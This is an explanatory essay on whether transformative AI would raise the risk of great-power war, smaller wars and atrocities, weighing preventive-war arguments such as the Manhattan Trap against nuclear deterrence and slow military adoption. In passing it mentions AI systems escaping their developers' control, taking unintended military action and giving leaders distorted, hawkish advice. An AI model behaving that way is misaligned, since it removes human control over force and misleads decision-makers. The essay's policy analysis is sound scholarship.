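# Would Transformative AI Raise the Risk of Interstate War and Mass Atrocities?

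## What the question means and the ideas it needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Political scientists, AI researchers and human rights lawyers disagree about whether it would make the world more violent, partly because they have different kinds of violence in mind. Some are thinking of nuclear war between the United States and China, others of an engineered epidemic, and others of a government that uses automated surveillance to round up a minority. These have different causes, so an argument about one may not apply to another.

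### Four outcomes

A great power is a state able to project military force worldwide, which today means mainly the United States, China and Russia. Most writing on advanced AI and conflict focuses on war between great powers. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) attribute this focus to the belief that a clash between nuclear-armed rivals carries the greatest risk of catastrophe.

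Other wars between states, in which at most one side is a great power, are a separate outcome. Examples include Russia's war against Ukraine and the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan. Such wars matter because of the people they kill and because great powers may join them on opposite sides.

The remaining outcomes are killings of civilians. Governments can kill or persecute their own people in peacetime or under cover of war. Non-state actors (groups or individuals that are not governments) can also kill on a large scale, and a common worry is that AI would let much smaller groups do so. Civil war is a separate category, though much mass killing happens during civil wars.

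### When mass killing is an atrocity crime

The United Nations uses "atrocity crimes" to mean genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, defines all three. Genocide is killing, or one of four other listed acts, with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. War crimes are serious breaches of the law of armed conflict, so they can occur only in war. Crimes against humanity can also occur in peacetime. Besides killing, Article 7 also covers enslavement, deportation, unlawful imprisonment, torture, persecution, enforced disappearance and apartheid.

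A murder becomes a crime against humanity when it forms part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population and the killer knows of that attack. "Attack" here means a course of conduct in which people repeatedly commit the listed acts, such as murder, in pursuit of the policy of a state or an organisation.

Soldiers who kill on government orders easily meet the policy test, but whether non-state groups can meet it is disputed. When judges of the International Criminal Court (2010) authorised an investigation into violence in Kenya, they relied on earlier rulings that any organisation can qualify if it is capable of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The organisation need not write its policy down, but someone has to plan, direct or organise the violence, so spontaneous or isolated acts do not qualify. Judge Hans-Peter Kaul disagreed, arguing that the organisation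 had to resemble a state, and he found none in Kenya that did. *Beyond State Crimes* (2014), a law article on the same question, supports the wider reading. The judges also noted a 1996 commentary by the UN's International Law Commission, under which a person who acts alone, on a private plan and without encouragement from any government or group, does not commit a crime against humanity.

The Court cannot try terrorism. Someone who acted alone and killed people with a home-made pathogen would therefore normally be guilty of murder or terrorism under national law, however many died. If the killer intended to destroy an ethnic or religious group, it might be genocide, since Article 6 does not require a state or organizational policy. A sect that planned a series of such attacks could be guilty of crimes against humanity. An armed group that used a pathogen in a civil war could be guilty of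 a war crime, at least in states that have accepted the 2017 amendment on biological weapons.

The legal label affects who is watching for the crime. The Stimson Center's *Technological Change and the UN Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes* (2022) reviewed the UN's framework for spotting atrocity risks early. The framework's risk factors include the capacity to commit atrocities, which usually takes personnel and resources, and signs of a plan or policy to attack civilians. A lone attacker would show few of these factors.

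### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all of these tasks. Both terms describe what a system can do, whereas "transformative" describes its effect on the world. Cheap specialised systems might remake economies and armies without general intelligence, and an AGI might change little for years if ministries and armies were slow to adopt it.

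Writers define artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a set of essays written for the American research institute RAND and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. The editors let each contributor define AGI, and most definitions roughly described a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or beyond the human level, with some autonomy.

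By autumn 2026 AI was widely used by civilians and had reached the battlefield, but its effect on national power was still disputed. In February, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, that roughly one person in ten worldwide was using large AI models and that the United States had more than five million processors dedicated to AI. They judged that AI on this scale had not yet changed the foundations of any nation's power, either because the systems were not capable enough or because nobody had found the right way to use them. Later in the year, Kempkey and colleagues wrote that AI tools tested in combat were already spreading, though drug cartels and similar groups had so far gained human skill from war zones, not AI tools. None of the security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed claimed to know what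 would come next. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, described leaders as caught between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

### How much violence there is already

Any effect of AI would start from a level of violence that had already risen steeply by 2025. The standard source is the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish register whose counts go back to 1946. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025) initially counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, then a record. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted 65 in 2025, a new record. Thirteen of the 65 were wars, meaning they caused at least 1,000 battle deaths that year.

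Only eight of the 65 were conflicts between states, but that is four times the number in 2023 and the most since the count began. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), which uses the same data, lists conflicts between Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and Thailand and Cambodia, as well as several confrontations involving Israel, Iran, Yemen and the United States. None of the listed conflicts was between two great powers.

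Uppsala University counted about 244,600 deaths from organised violence in 2025. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for at least 94,700 of them, about 62 per cent of all battle deaths in the world. A single war between states can thus kill more people than dozens of internal conflicts combined, so the small number of such wars understates their importance.

The nearest yearly measure of atrocities is one-sided violence, the deliberate killing of civilians by a government or an armed group. *Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026) reports 14,200 such deaths in 2024 and 76,500 in 2025, the most since the Rwandan genocide in 1994. Most of the increase came from Sudan, where the Sudan Founding Alliance, a paramilitary force, captured the city of El Fasher and massacres followed. (Rustad's total for all organised violence, over 255,000 deaths, is somewhat higher than Uppsala's.)

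A single massacre can multiply the world figure in this baseline, so a rise or fall over a year or two would be weak evidence of an effect from AI. The figure also covers only deaths, but imprisonment, deportation and persecution can all be crimes against humanity even when nobody dies. The Stimson Center cites China's use of large-scale surveillance in its repression of the Uyghurs, a case that hardly registers in a count of deaths. If AI made persecution easier but not more lethal, these statistics would not show the change.

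### Why rational states fight

War is hard to explain because both sides know beforehand that it will kill people and destroy wealth. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the example of a strong state with an 80 per cent chance of beating a weak one. If both know the odds, they could split whatever they are quarrelling over roughly 80 to 20, and both would be better off than if they fought, because they would avoid the losses of war.

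The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that a settlement of this kind exists under very broad conditions, and asked what keeps rational leaders from finding it. Several familiar accounts of war do not answer that question. The absence of a world government explains why states are free to fight, and a leader's hope of gaining more than they lose explains why fighting may look attractive, but neither explains why the two sides do not reach a settlement that would spare them both the losses of war.

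One of his answers is private information. Leaders know more than their rivals about their own forces and willingness to fight, and they have reason to bluff, since a state that looks strong gets better terms. Their rivals therefore cannot simply take their word, and diplomacy may be unable to establish who is stronger or more determined without a real risk of war.

Another explanation for war is the commitment problem. Both sides would prefer some deal to war, but one of them will later be able to break it, and no court can enforce it. Preventive war, an attack made to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, is an example. Fearon argued that the cause is the rising state's inability to commit, rather than its growth in itself. While it is still weak, it has every reason to offer the declining state concessions to avoid an attack, but it cannot bind itself to honour them once it is strong.

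He also considered indivisible stakes, which by their nature allow no compromise, such as which prince should sit on the throne of Spain. He thought this explanation the least convincing of the three, because states can usually pay compensation, link the dispute to other issues or take turns. Powell (2006) argued that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems.

The theory assumes that leaders weigh the costs of war and that each state acts as a single actor. Fearon set aside cases where rulers enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs, though he believed these cases were very important in practice. AI could plausibly contribute to war in three ways. A secret breakthrough would be an extreme form of private information, and a fast breakthrough could make today's agreements worthless to whichever state fell behind. Some of the experts whom Pruet and colleagues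 consulted feared the third, that AI would make it politically easier to go to war.

### Raising a risk, making it likely, and when

The claim that AI raises the risk of war compares the chance of war with the technology to the chance without it. War may be unlikely in both cases. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI doubled the chance of a great-power war over some period from 2 to 4 per cent. Peace would still be far more likely, but the increase would be very serious if the war were nuclear. Kempkey and colleagues say that when they call an increase in some risk "highly likely", they mean its direction and not its size. They also assume that capable AI will reach smaller states and non-state groups.

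Conflicts between states rose from two to eight in two years, which PRIO attributes to geopolitical rivalry, border disputes and regional escalation. AI use spread across the world in the same two years, but the timing alone does not show that AI contributed to the rise.

The dangers while states are developing and adopting the technology may also differ from the dangers afterward. In the essays by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps places the main danger before AGI arrives, during a long period when no state knows how far its rivals have got. On her account, a faster race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also requires competitors to be open about their progress, and the editors leave unresolved whether they would be. Karl Mueller adds that stability depends on what leaders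 believe about a rival's AI, whether or not those beliefs are true. Weapons within the reach of small groups would pose a different problem, because the danger would continue after the race no matter who won.

### Four views

Writers on the subject take four broad positions, and some hold more than one.

1. A race for advanced AI would bring great-power war, because a state that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others, has a motive to strike first.
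2. Nuclear deterrence and slow adoption would keep the peace, because AI is unlikely to let any state disarm a nuclear rival in one blow, as Fearon argues in his essay for Kreps and colleagues, and because armies take a long time to absorb new technology.
3. Small groups and smaller wars are the greater danger, because AI could put biological and cyber weapons into many more hands, a prospect that worries Fearon more than war between great powers does.
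4. Governments would find atrocities easier to commit, because AI can do much of the tracking and targeting of victims for which they have until now needed large numbers of willing people.

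## The view that a race for advanced AI would bring great-power war

The fear that AI could cause a war between great powers rests mainly on the commitment problem, in which a state that is about to fall far behind may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. People who hold this view think AI could shift power so fast and so far that even nuclear-armed states would face this choice.

### What the winner of a race would gain

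*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military superiority that AI might give a state. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overwhelm its rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's critical infrastructure, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent nuclear retaliation, which would leave its rivals at its mercy. Whether any AI could give a state this power is disputed.

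Hendrycks and colleagues expect such a lead to come from AI that does AI research. Suppose a system matches the world's best AI researchers, works at 100 times human pace and runs in 10,000 copies. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take one year, and a six-month head start would equal five years of progress at the old pace. They think the leader's advantage might last for years or indefinitely, and that merely pursuing it could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes".

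A government crash programme to build advanced AI would be an obvious target. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to build AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine such a programme housed in a compound in the American desert, easy to watch by satellite and vulnerable to attack. They do not believe China would wait for the United States to finish and then dictate terms. They do not think war is inevitable, because mutual threats of sabotage might hold everyone back, but the sabotage they have in mind ranges from covert hacking to strikes on data centres.

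### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, turn this danger into an argument against racing. They do not claim that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. They borrow that assumption from people who want the United States to race, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and ask what a rival with the same beliefs would do. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

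1. The first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage over all others, because it will no longer have to fear nuclear retaliation.
2. Governments know this, and they care above all about their own survival.
3. The United States must therefore build superintelligence before China does.
4. China, reasoning in the same way, must see an American project as a threat to its existence.
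5. China cannot wait to find out how the United States will use its advantage, because by then nothing will deter the United States.
6. China therefore has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds, even at some risk of nuclear war.

An advocate of racing who accepts the first three steps will find it hard to reject the fourth. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to reject it. First, China might not have grasped what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing either, and the United States would have no reason to hurry. Second, the United States might hide its progress, but a project of this size would show in its energy use, supply chains and the movements of its researchers. Third, China might think its own chances of winning were good enough that it need not attack. That would require a very close race, whereas Aschenbrenner's case for racing depends on a comfortable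 lead, part of which the United States could use to make its AI safe.

If China can steal the results of the American project, it can keep pace, and the United States gains little from racing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among the downsides of a race and think espionage could make any lead short-lived. If American security stops the spying, China loses its peaceful way of catching up and has more reason to attack. Tight security would probably also mean gathering the work in a few places, where a single strike could do more damage.

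The sixth step needs the most defending. Katzke and Futerman concede that full nuclear retaliation would threaten China about as badly as an American superintelligence would. They reply that China might judge that a war would stay limited and try a limited attack, by hacking, with conventional weapons or even with tactical nuclear weapons. The expectation of a limited war might make an attack without nuclear weapons more likely. They also cite a war game, run by Gruetzemacher and colleagues in 2024, in which states that were falling behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But such a game shows at most what people do once they accept that the technology is decisive, and whether it is decisive is the point in dispute.

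Katzke and Futerman call such an attack "preemptive", but it would be preventive, because the attacker would not be responding to an imminent attack. It would be driven by what Scott Silverstone calls fear of the future in the Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone*.

### The power shift in numbers

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows when a state in this position would fight. Two states share something worth 1 in each period, such as influence over a region. Each state values a gain next period at 0.9 of the same gain now, so owning the whole stake forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. A war permanently settles who owns the stake, and each side loses 1 by fighting. The declining state has a 0.5 probability of winning a war today, but its rival is about to acquire advanced AI, which will reduce that probability to 0.05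 from next period onward.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 = 5, minus the cost of 1, which leaves 4.

If the declining state keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole stake this period, worth 1. Next period the rising state could fight and expect 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5, so it will not settle for less. That leaves the declining state at most 1.5, which is the 0.5 it could expect to win in a war plus the 1 its rival saves by not fighting. Since the declining state values next period's gains at 0.9, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35 to it. It therefore fights now, because fighting is worth 4.

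A permanent even split would leave both states better off than war, giving each 5 instead of the 4 it expects from fighting. The rising state would gladly promise this split today, but the declining state knows that the rising state could get at least 8.5 next period by breaking its promise.

Now suppose that war does damage worth 5 to each side. Fighting is then worth 5 − 5 = 0, which is less than any share of the stake, so the motive for war disappears. (With these odds, the motive lasts only while the damage to each side is less than about 1.9.) Nuclear weapons raise this damage so much that even victory is ruinous, so they can remove the motive for war without changing who would win.

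Katzke and Futerman in effect claim that a state making a limited attack may risk a smaller loss than it seems. Suppose an all-out nuclear war would mean a loss of 50. If a strike on some data centres had a 2 per cent chance of leading to one, the expected loss would be 1, and the declining state would attack. If the chance were 10 per cent, the expected loss would be 5, and the state would not attack. Nobody knows the chance of escalation, so the decision to attack could depend on a leader's guess.

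The losses from a war also matter only in proportion to the stake. If the stake were worth 5 per period, a war with losses of 5 would be as tempting as a war with losses of 1 was before. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) similarly write that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again if its rival were about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

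The speed of the shift also matters. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only from 0.5 to 0.45 in the next period, peace could be worth as much as 1 + 0.9 × (4.5 + 1) = 5.95 to it, and it would have no reason to fight. A slow decline leaves time to renegotiate at every step, so AI could cause a war in this way only if it shifted a large amount of power faster than the two sides could strike new bargains.

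The model assumes that both sides know the odds, but real governments would not. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. Both governments could then expect to win. Private information of this kind is Fearon's other explanation for war, and it does not require a shift in power.

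### Cutting corners

A race would also make the competitors careless, Miles Brundage warns in "Unbridled AI competition invites disaster", his essay for the RAND and Perry World House collection. Rendall and colleagues write that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. Each side is therefore tempted to skip precautions, and the least careful may finish first. Brundage says competitors also neglect security. Poor security makes theft easier, which keeps the race close and leaves even less time for precautions.

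Carelessness in developing AI gives a rival a separate reason to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that lost control of a very powerful AI would endanger every other state. China might therefore want to stop a reckless American project even if it did not fear American intentions. Making the AI obedient would not solve the problem, since a superintelligence that did exactly what Washington wanted would also threaten China's survival.

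Governments might accept enormous risks in such a race. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, with human survival at stake. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which will either escape control or put the United States at China's mercy. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will go ahead, because holding back seems riskier. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a risk of 10 per cent or more.

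Even so, Katzke and Futerman do not think states are doomed to race. They give each side a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. Each side would therefore hold back if it were sure the other would, and races only out of distrust. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) has the prisoner's dilemma in its title. Which game fits depends on what would happen to the winner. If a state could safely enjoy its superintelligence, racing alone would be its best outcome, and the prisoner's dilemma would fit. Katzke and Futerman think the winner would probably lose control of the system, or see its own democracy give way to whoever ran the project.

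### How likely a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply the general theory of preventive war to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, and reach a much less alarming conclusion. RAND later published the analysis as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discusses it in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, and quotes passages in which Burdette and Demelash name four variables.

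The first is the expected shift in power. Pressure to attack is highest if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever develops it first will stay ahead. Clark explains that if AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armies, states may feel they have time to catch up.

The second variable is whether an attack would work. It is more likely to succeed if AGI depends on a few enormous data centres, and less likely if the owner has dispersed and hardened them and built spares. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient, whoever is ahead. Even a successful strike might only delay a rival. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let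 people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and they doubt that cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme.

Third, a strike makes sense only if the attacker expects to avoid a general war that would leave it no better off than the AGI it feared would have. Between the United States and China, that means avoiding nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. From the outside, a data centre training a superintelligence may look much like one serving a search engine.

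The fourth is how strongly leaders believe that conflict with the rival is inevitable, whether as war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger. Katzke and Futerman's argument relies heavily on this belief. Power shifts frighten states that already expect the worst of each other. Britain and France would also fall far behind the United States if it built superintelligence, but nobody expects them to bomb American data centres.

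Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The more likely attacker would therefore be the state that already had AGI, striking a rival that was about to catch up, whereas in Katzke and Futerman's trap the state that is behind attacks the leader.

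Based on the model, a possible reason is that a state with AGI might expect to lose less in a war against an opponent without it. It also would not have to guess what the technology could do. Similarly, in both of the historical examples that Hendrycks and colleagues give, a state with the bomb would have attacked one without it: the philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place.

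Burdette and Demelash base their judgement on scenarios, since there are no past cases of AGI to study. But the calculation behind the Manhattan Trap leads to war only when all four variables favour it, and its proponents have mainly shown that this could happen.

### Whether leaders would believe it

Every version of the argument requires leaders to believe in superintelligence before it exists. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger of war seriously, think many leaders will dismiss the idea as science fiction. That would make governments complacent about losing control of AI, but it would also make them less likely to start a war over AI.

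President Trump's government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected the winner of the AI race to rule the world would be unlikely to do that, although Trump sounds as if he believes it when he writes "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to Rendall and colleagues, China does not talk or behave in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first either. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, who thinks "US-associated actors" have created and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. If he is right, the second step of the trap, that governments know what is at stake, does not yet hold for China.

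Beliefs can change quickly, however. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk war if it became evident that its rival's leading AIs were improving themselves at an accelerating rate. They write that the early stages are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents now do so much of the work of building AI. A leader unwilling to go to war over a forecast might do so after watching a rival's systems improve month after month.

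Timing would still matter. If the improvement took only days, an attacker would have no time to act, and if it took decades, rivals could adapt. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, says in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a rise to superintelligence over months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough could catch China unawares, though IAPS would find that surprising because progress has been so steady.

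Detecting a project is also easier than judging how advanced its AI is. The signs that Katzke and Futerman list, such as energy use and supply chains, show how big a project is but give little evidence of how capable its AI has become. A government could therefore attack because it wrongly believed its rival was close to superintelligence, or fail to react when its rival really was close.

There is a little evidence that believing AGI gives a first-mover advantage makes people more aggressive. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which RAND asked participants how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. However, a more aggressive response need not mean a military attack, and people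 in an exercise do not have to face the consequences of their choices.

Clark concludes from the RAND analysis that informing officials well about how powerful AI may become could make war more likely, if preventive attacks become more likely as leaders take AGI more seriously. The conclusion is uncomfortable because most people would say that officials ought to understand AI's potential power.

### Taiwan's chips

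A war over AI could begin with an attack on an American or Chinese data centre, but it could also begin over Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war.

Chips matter so much because they may come to determine how much work a country can do. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI agents to rival skilled workers, so that a country's power would depend on how capable its AI was and how many chips were available to run it. Losing access to new chips would then be rather like losing part of the workforce, so a state might care about Taiwan even if it had no interest in superintelligence.

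Taiwan could also look like a safer target than the United States itself. China could slow American AI by blockading the island or destroying its chip factories, and it might think this less likely to bring nuclear retaliation. In the model, that lowers the losses China expects from fighting. China might be mistaken, since the United States could treat such an attack as the start of a general war. Seizing the factories intact would be much harder than stopping them, so the chips themselves give China little reason to invade and more reason to cut off the American supply, provided that it can bear losing its own.

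Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more advanced chips at home so that it no longer depends on Taiwan. In the long run, this would reduce China's ability to hurt American AI through Taiwan. While the new factories were being built, however, China would know that its leverage was shrinking and would have a reason to use it early.

This route to war requires much less of leaders than an attack on data centres would. They would only have to think that chips are vital to national power, and they would be acting on a territorial dispute much older than the AI race. AI would therefore be only one of several causes of a war over Taiwan, and its contribution would be hard to judge.

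## The view that deterrence and slow adoption would keep the peace

People who doubt that AI would bring a great-power war point out that the United States, China and Russia can already destroy one another's cities. They think AI is unlikely to take that ability away, and that armies would adopt AI slowly enough for rivals to adjust. Some even think AI could make war less likely.

### Why wealth no longer decides survival

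James Fearon, whose theory of war explains the commitment problem, argues in his essay for Kreps and colleagues that deterrence and slow adoption would keep the peace. He uses "AGI" to mean anything from today's systems to superintelligence, so that his argument covers all of them.

Fearon thinks people misunderstand what nuclear weapons changed. The bombs are hugely destructive, but he follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in stressing that a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945, unless a state had a strong ally, its safety depended on how many soldiers, tanks and aircraft it had compared with its enemies, and those numbers depended on its population and wealth.

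North Korea is his example. It has less than half as many people as South Korea and about 2 per cent as many as China, and its economy is tiny. Without nuclear weapons it would be almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. With them, it is quite safe from invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but these have not enabled it to overthrow the Kim government or to make it stop developing nuclear weapons. (North Korea is not a perfect test, because it could also do terrible damage to nearby Seoul with conventional missiles.)

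Fearon applies the same reasoning to AI. Even if AGI made the American economy many times larger than China's, the United States could not safely invade China. To do so, it would need AI that could destroy all of China's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets, and he considers both unlikely. If he is right, the Manhattan Trap fails at its fifth step, which assumes that nothing will deter the United States once it has superintelligence.

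Kroenig and Gopalaswamy (2018) give the balance of power between nuclear states more weight. In *Will disruptive technology cause nuclear war?*, they argue that new technology is most likely to cause a nuclear conflict by upsetting that balance. Pruet and colleagues point out that general-purpose inventions and long-run economic growth have often changed the balance more than any particular weapon. Fearon accepts that power still matters in some cases. He agrees that better drones and targeting might let a state seize territory that a nuclear rival does not consider vital, and that AI could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

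### An auction in risk

Nuclear states can still have crises and even fight. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent.

In a simple model of a nuclear standoff, a state gets 0 if it gives way, gains *v* if it stands firm and its rival backs down, and loses *C* if there is a nuclear war. If standing firm leads to war with probability *p*, its expected value is (1 − *p*)*v* − *pC*. The state will stand firm as long as *p* is below *v*/(*v* + *C*).

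Suppose a nuclear war would be a loss of 100 for each side. A government fighting for its own survival might value winning at 50, so it would accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 50/150, or about 33 per cent. An invader that valued winning at only 5 would give up once the risk passed 5/105, or about 5 per cent. Neither threshold depends on the size of the two armies.

But if both sides valued winning at 50, both would accept a risk of up to 33 per cent, and the crisis would be extremely dangerous. Fearon says that the risk of nuclear war grows with how much the states care about the dispute, citing Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan. Deterrence is therefore much more reassuring if losing the AI race would be a setback than if it would mean the end of the state. Fearon's view that the stakes are low depends on his claim that AI cannot disarm a nuclear power. Leaders who did not believe this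 claim would accept risks as if their survival were at stake.

Nuclear weapons may also make smaller wars easier to start. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* traces this idea to the military writer B. H. Liddell Hart, who argued in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made total war less likely and limited wars more likely. Two nuclear powers might fight over an island or a border because each expects the other to stop short of nuclear war. Even if deterrence prevents nuclear war, AI could still affect the risk of these smaller wars.

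Fearon guesses that AI would favour defenders in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting make them easier to hit. Infobae's *El mundo debe tomar conciencia de los riesgos de la IA y la guerra* (2026) gives the optimistic reading of the war in Ukraine, which is that drones guided partly by AI have killed large numbers of Russian troops, and this should discourage other would-be conquerors. But it finds the pessimistic case stronger, because AI may help attackers as much as defenders and may let fighting escalate faster than people can stop it.

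Cyber attacks might also discourage aggression. A general who suspects the enemy has hacked his systems cannot be sure a complicated operation will work, so he has a reason not to begin one. Fearon calls this a possible "mild force for peace", provided both sides are about equally exposed. If one side could clear its own systems of intruders while crippling its enemy's, it would have more reason to attack.

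### From invention to military power

An AI that designed a brilliant weapon would not by itself make any army stronger. If it worked out how to make swarms of drones fight together extremely well, somebody would still have to build factories and production lines. The armed forces would then have to buy the drones, write new doctrine and train people to use them. At each stage, officials and companies would want different things and hold information they did not share. Fearon thinks this limits how organisations make decisions, and that a cleverer AI would not remove the limit.

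Officials with experience of military bureaucracies tend to agree. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on assimilation, and compared an army that cannot adopt it to a person with a wired jaw in front of a feast. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, told Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the US defence budget. He sees a competition to adopt the technology rather than an arms race in spending.

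War may also be a bad environment for AI. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) observes that most of AI's impressive applications come from business, where data is plentiful. In war, data is often missing or misleading, and the enemy has a strong incentive to make it worse. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) argues that strategic air power failed in the war on Iran even with AI's help. That is evidence against the idea that AI makes bombing decisive, though it is weak evidence about what much more capable systems could do.

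Slow adoption reduces the danger of preventive war because it spreads a shift in power over many years, which gives rivals time to negotiate new bargains. Karl Mueller, in another essay for Kreps and colleagues, assumes that major economies and militaries would need more than a few years to integrate AGI after it arrived. He suggests that China might be content to let the United States develop AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. A Chinese government with that plan would gain nothing by bombing American laboratories, because it would be relying on their work.

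One weakness of the friction argument is that AI could eventually do some of the organising itself. Pruet and colleagues recall that factories made poor use of electricity at first because they used it as a direct replacement for central mechanical power. They suspect that people are making a similar mistake with AI, but think a new generation of models might suddenly open up many new uses. If only one military exploited them, the gap between rivals could widen quickly.

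Leaders may also react to what they expect of AI long before their armies can use it. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, people often overestimate new technologies during an early period of hype. During such a period, a government might attack because it trusted its own AI too much or feared a rival's AI that barely worked.

### Six pathways to war

Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak take a broader view in "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't", which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published in July 2025. All four are researchers at RAND, which summarises their pathways roughly as follows:

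1. **Shifts in the balance of power:** AI gives a state a large military or economic advantage, and its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
2. **Preventive war:** leaders attack because they fear that a rival is about to gain such an advantage.
3. **Cheaper aggression:** AI lowers the cost of war in lives and money, so leaders are readier to start one.
4. **Social upheaval:** AI causes economic and social turmoil, and leaders try to deflect public anger abroad.
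5. **Accidents:** an AI system takes military action that nobody intended and starts or worsens a crisis.
6. **Distorted decisions:** AI advisers give leaders wrong or overly hawkish advice.

Burdette and colleagues conclude that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence makes aggression dangerous, and institutions and human oversight provide further protection. In his own essay, Mueller explains that even if AI made leaders more interested in using force, they would still have to decide that an attack was a good idea despite the likely retaliation.

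Nuclear deterrence works against the first two pathways for the reasons Fearon gives. It should also limit wars of distraction. A leader who wanted to divert angry voters would be foolish to start a conflict with a nuclear power, although they might be tempted to attack a weak neighbour.

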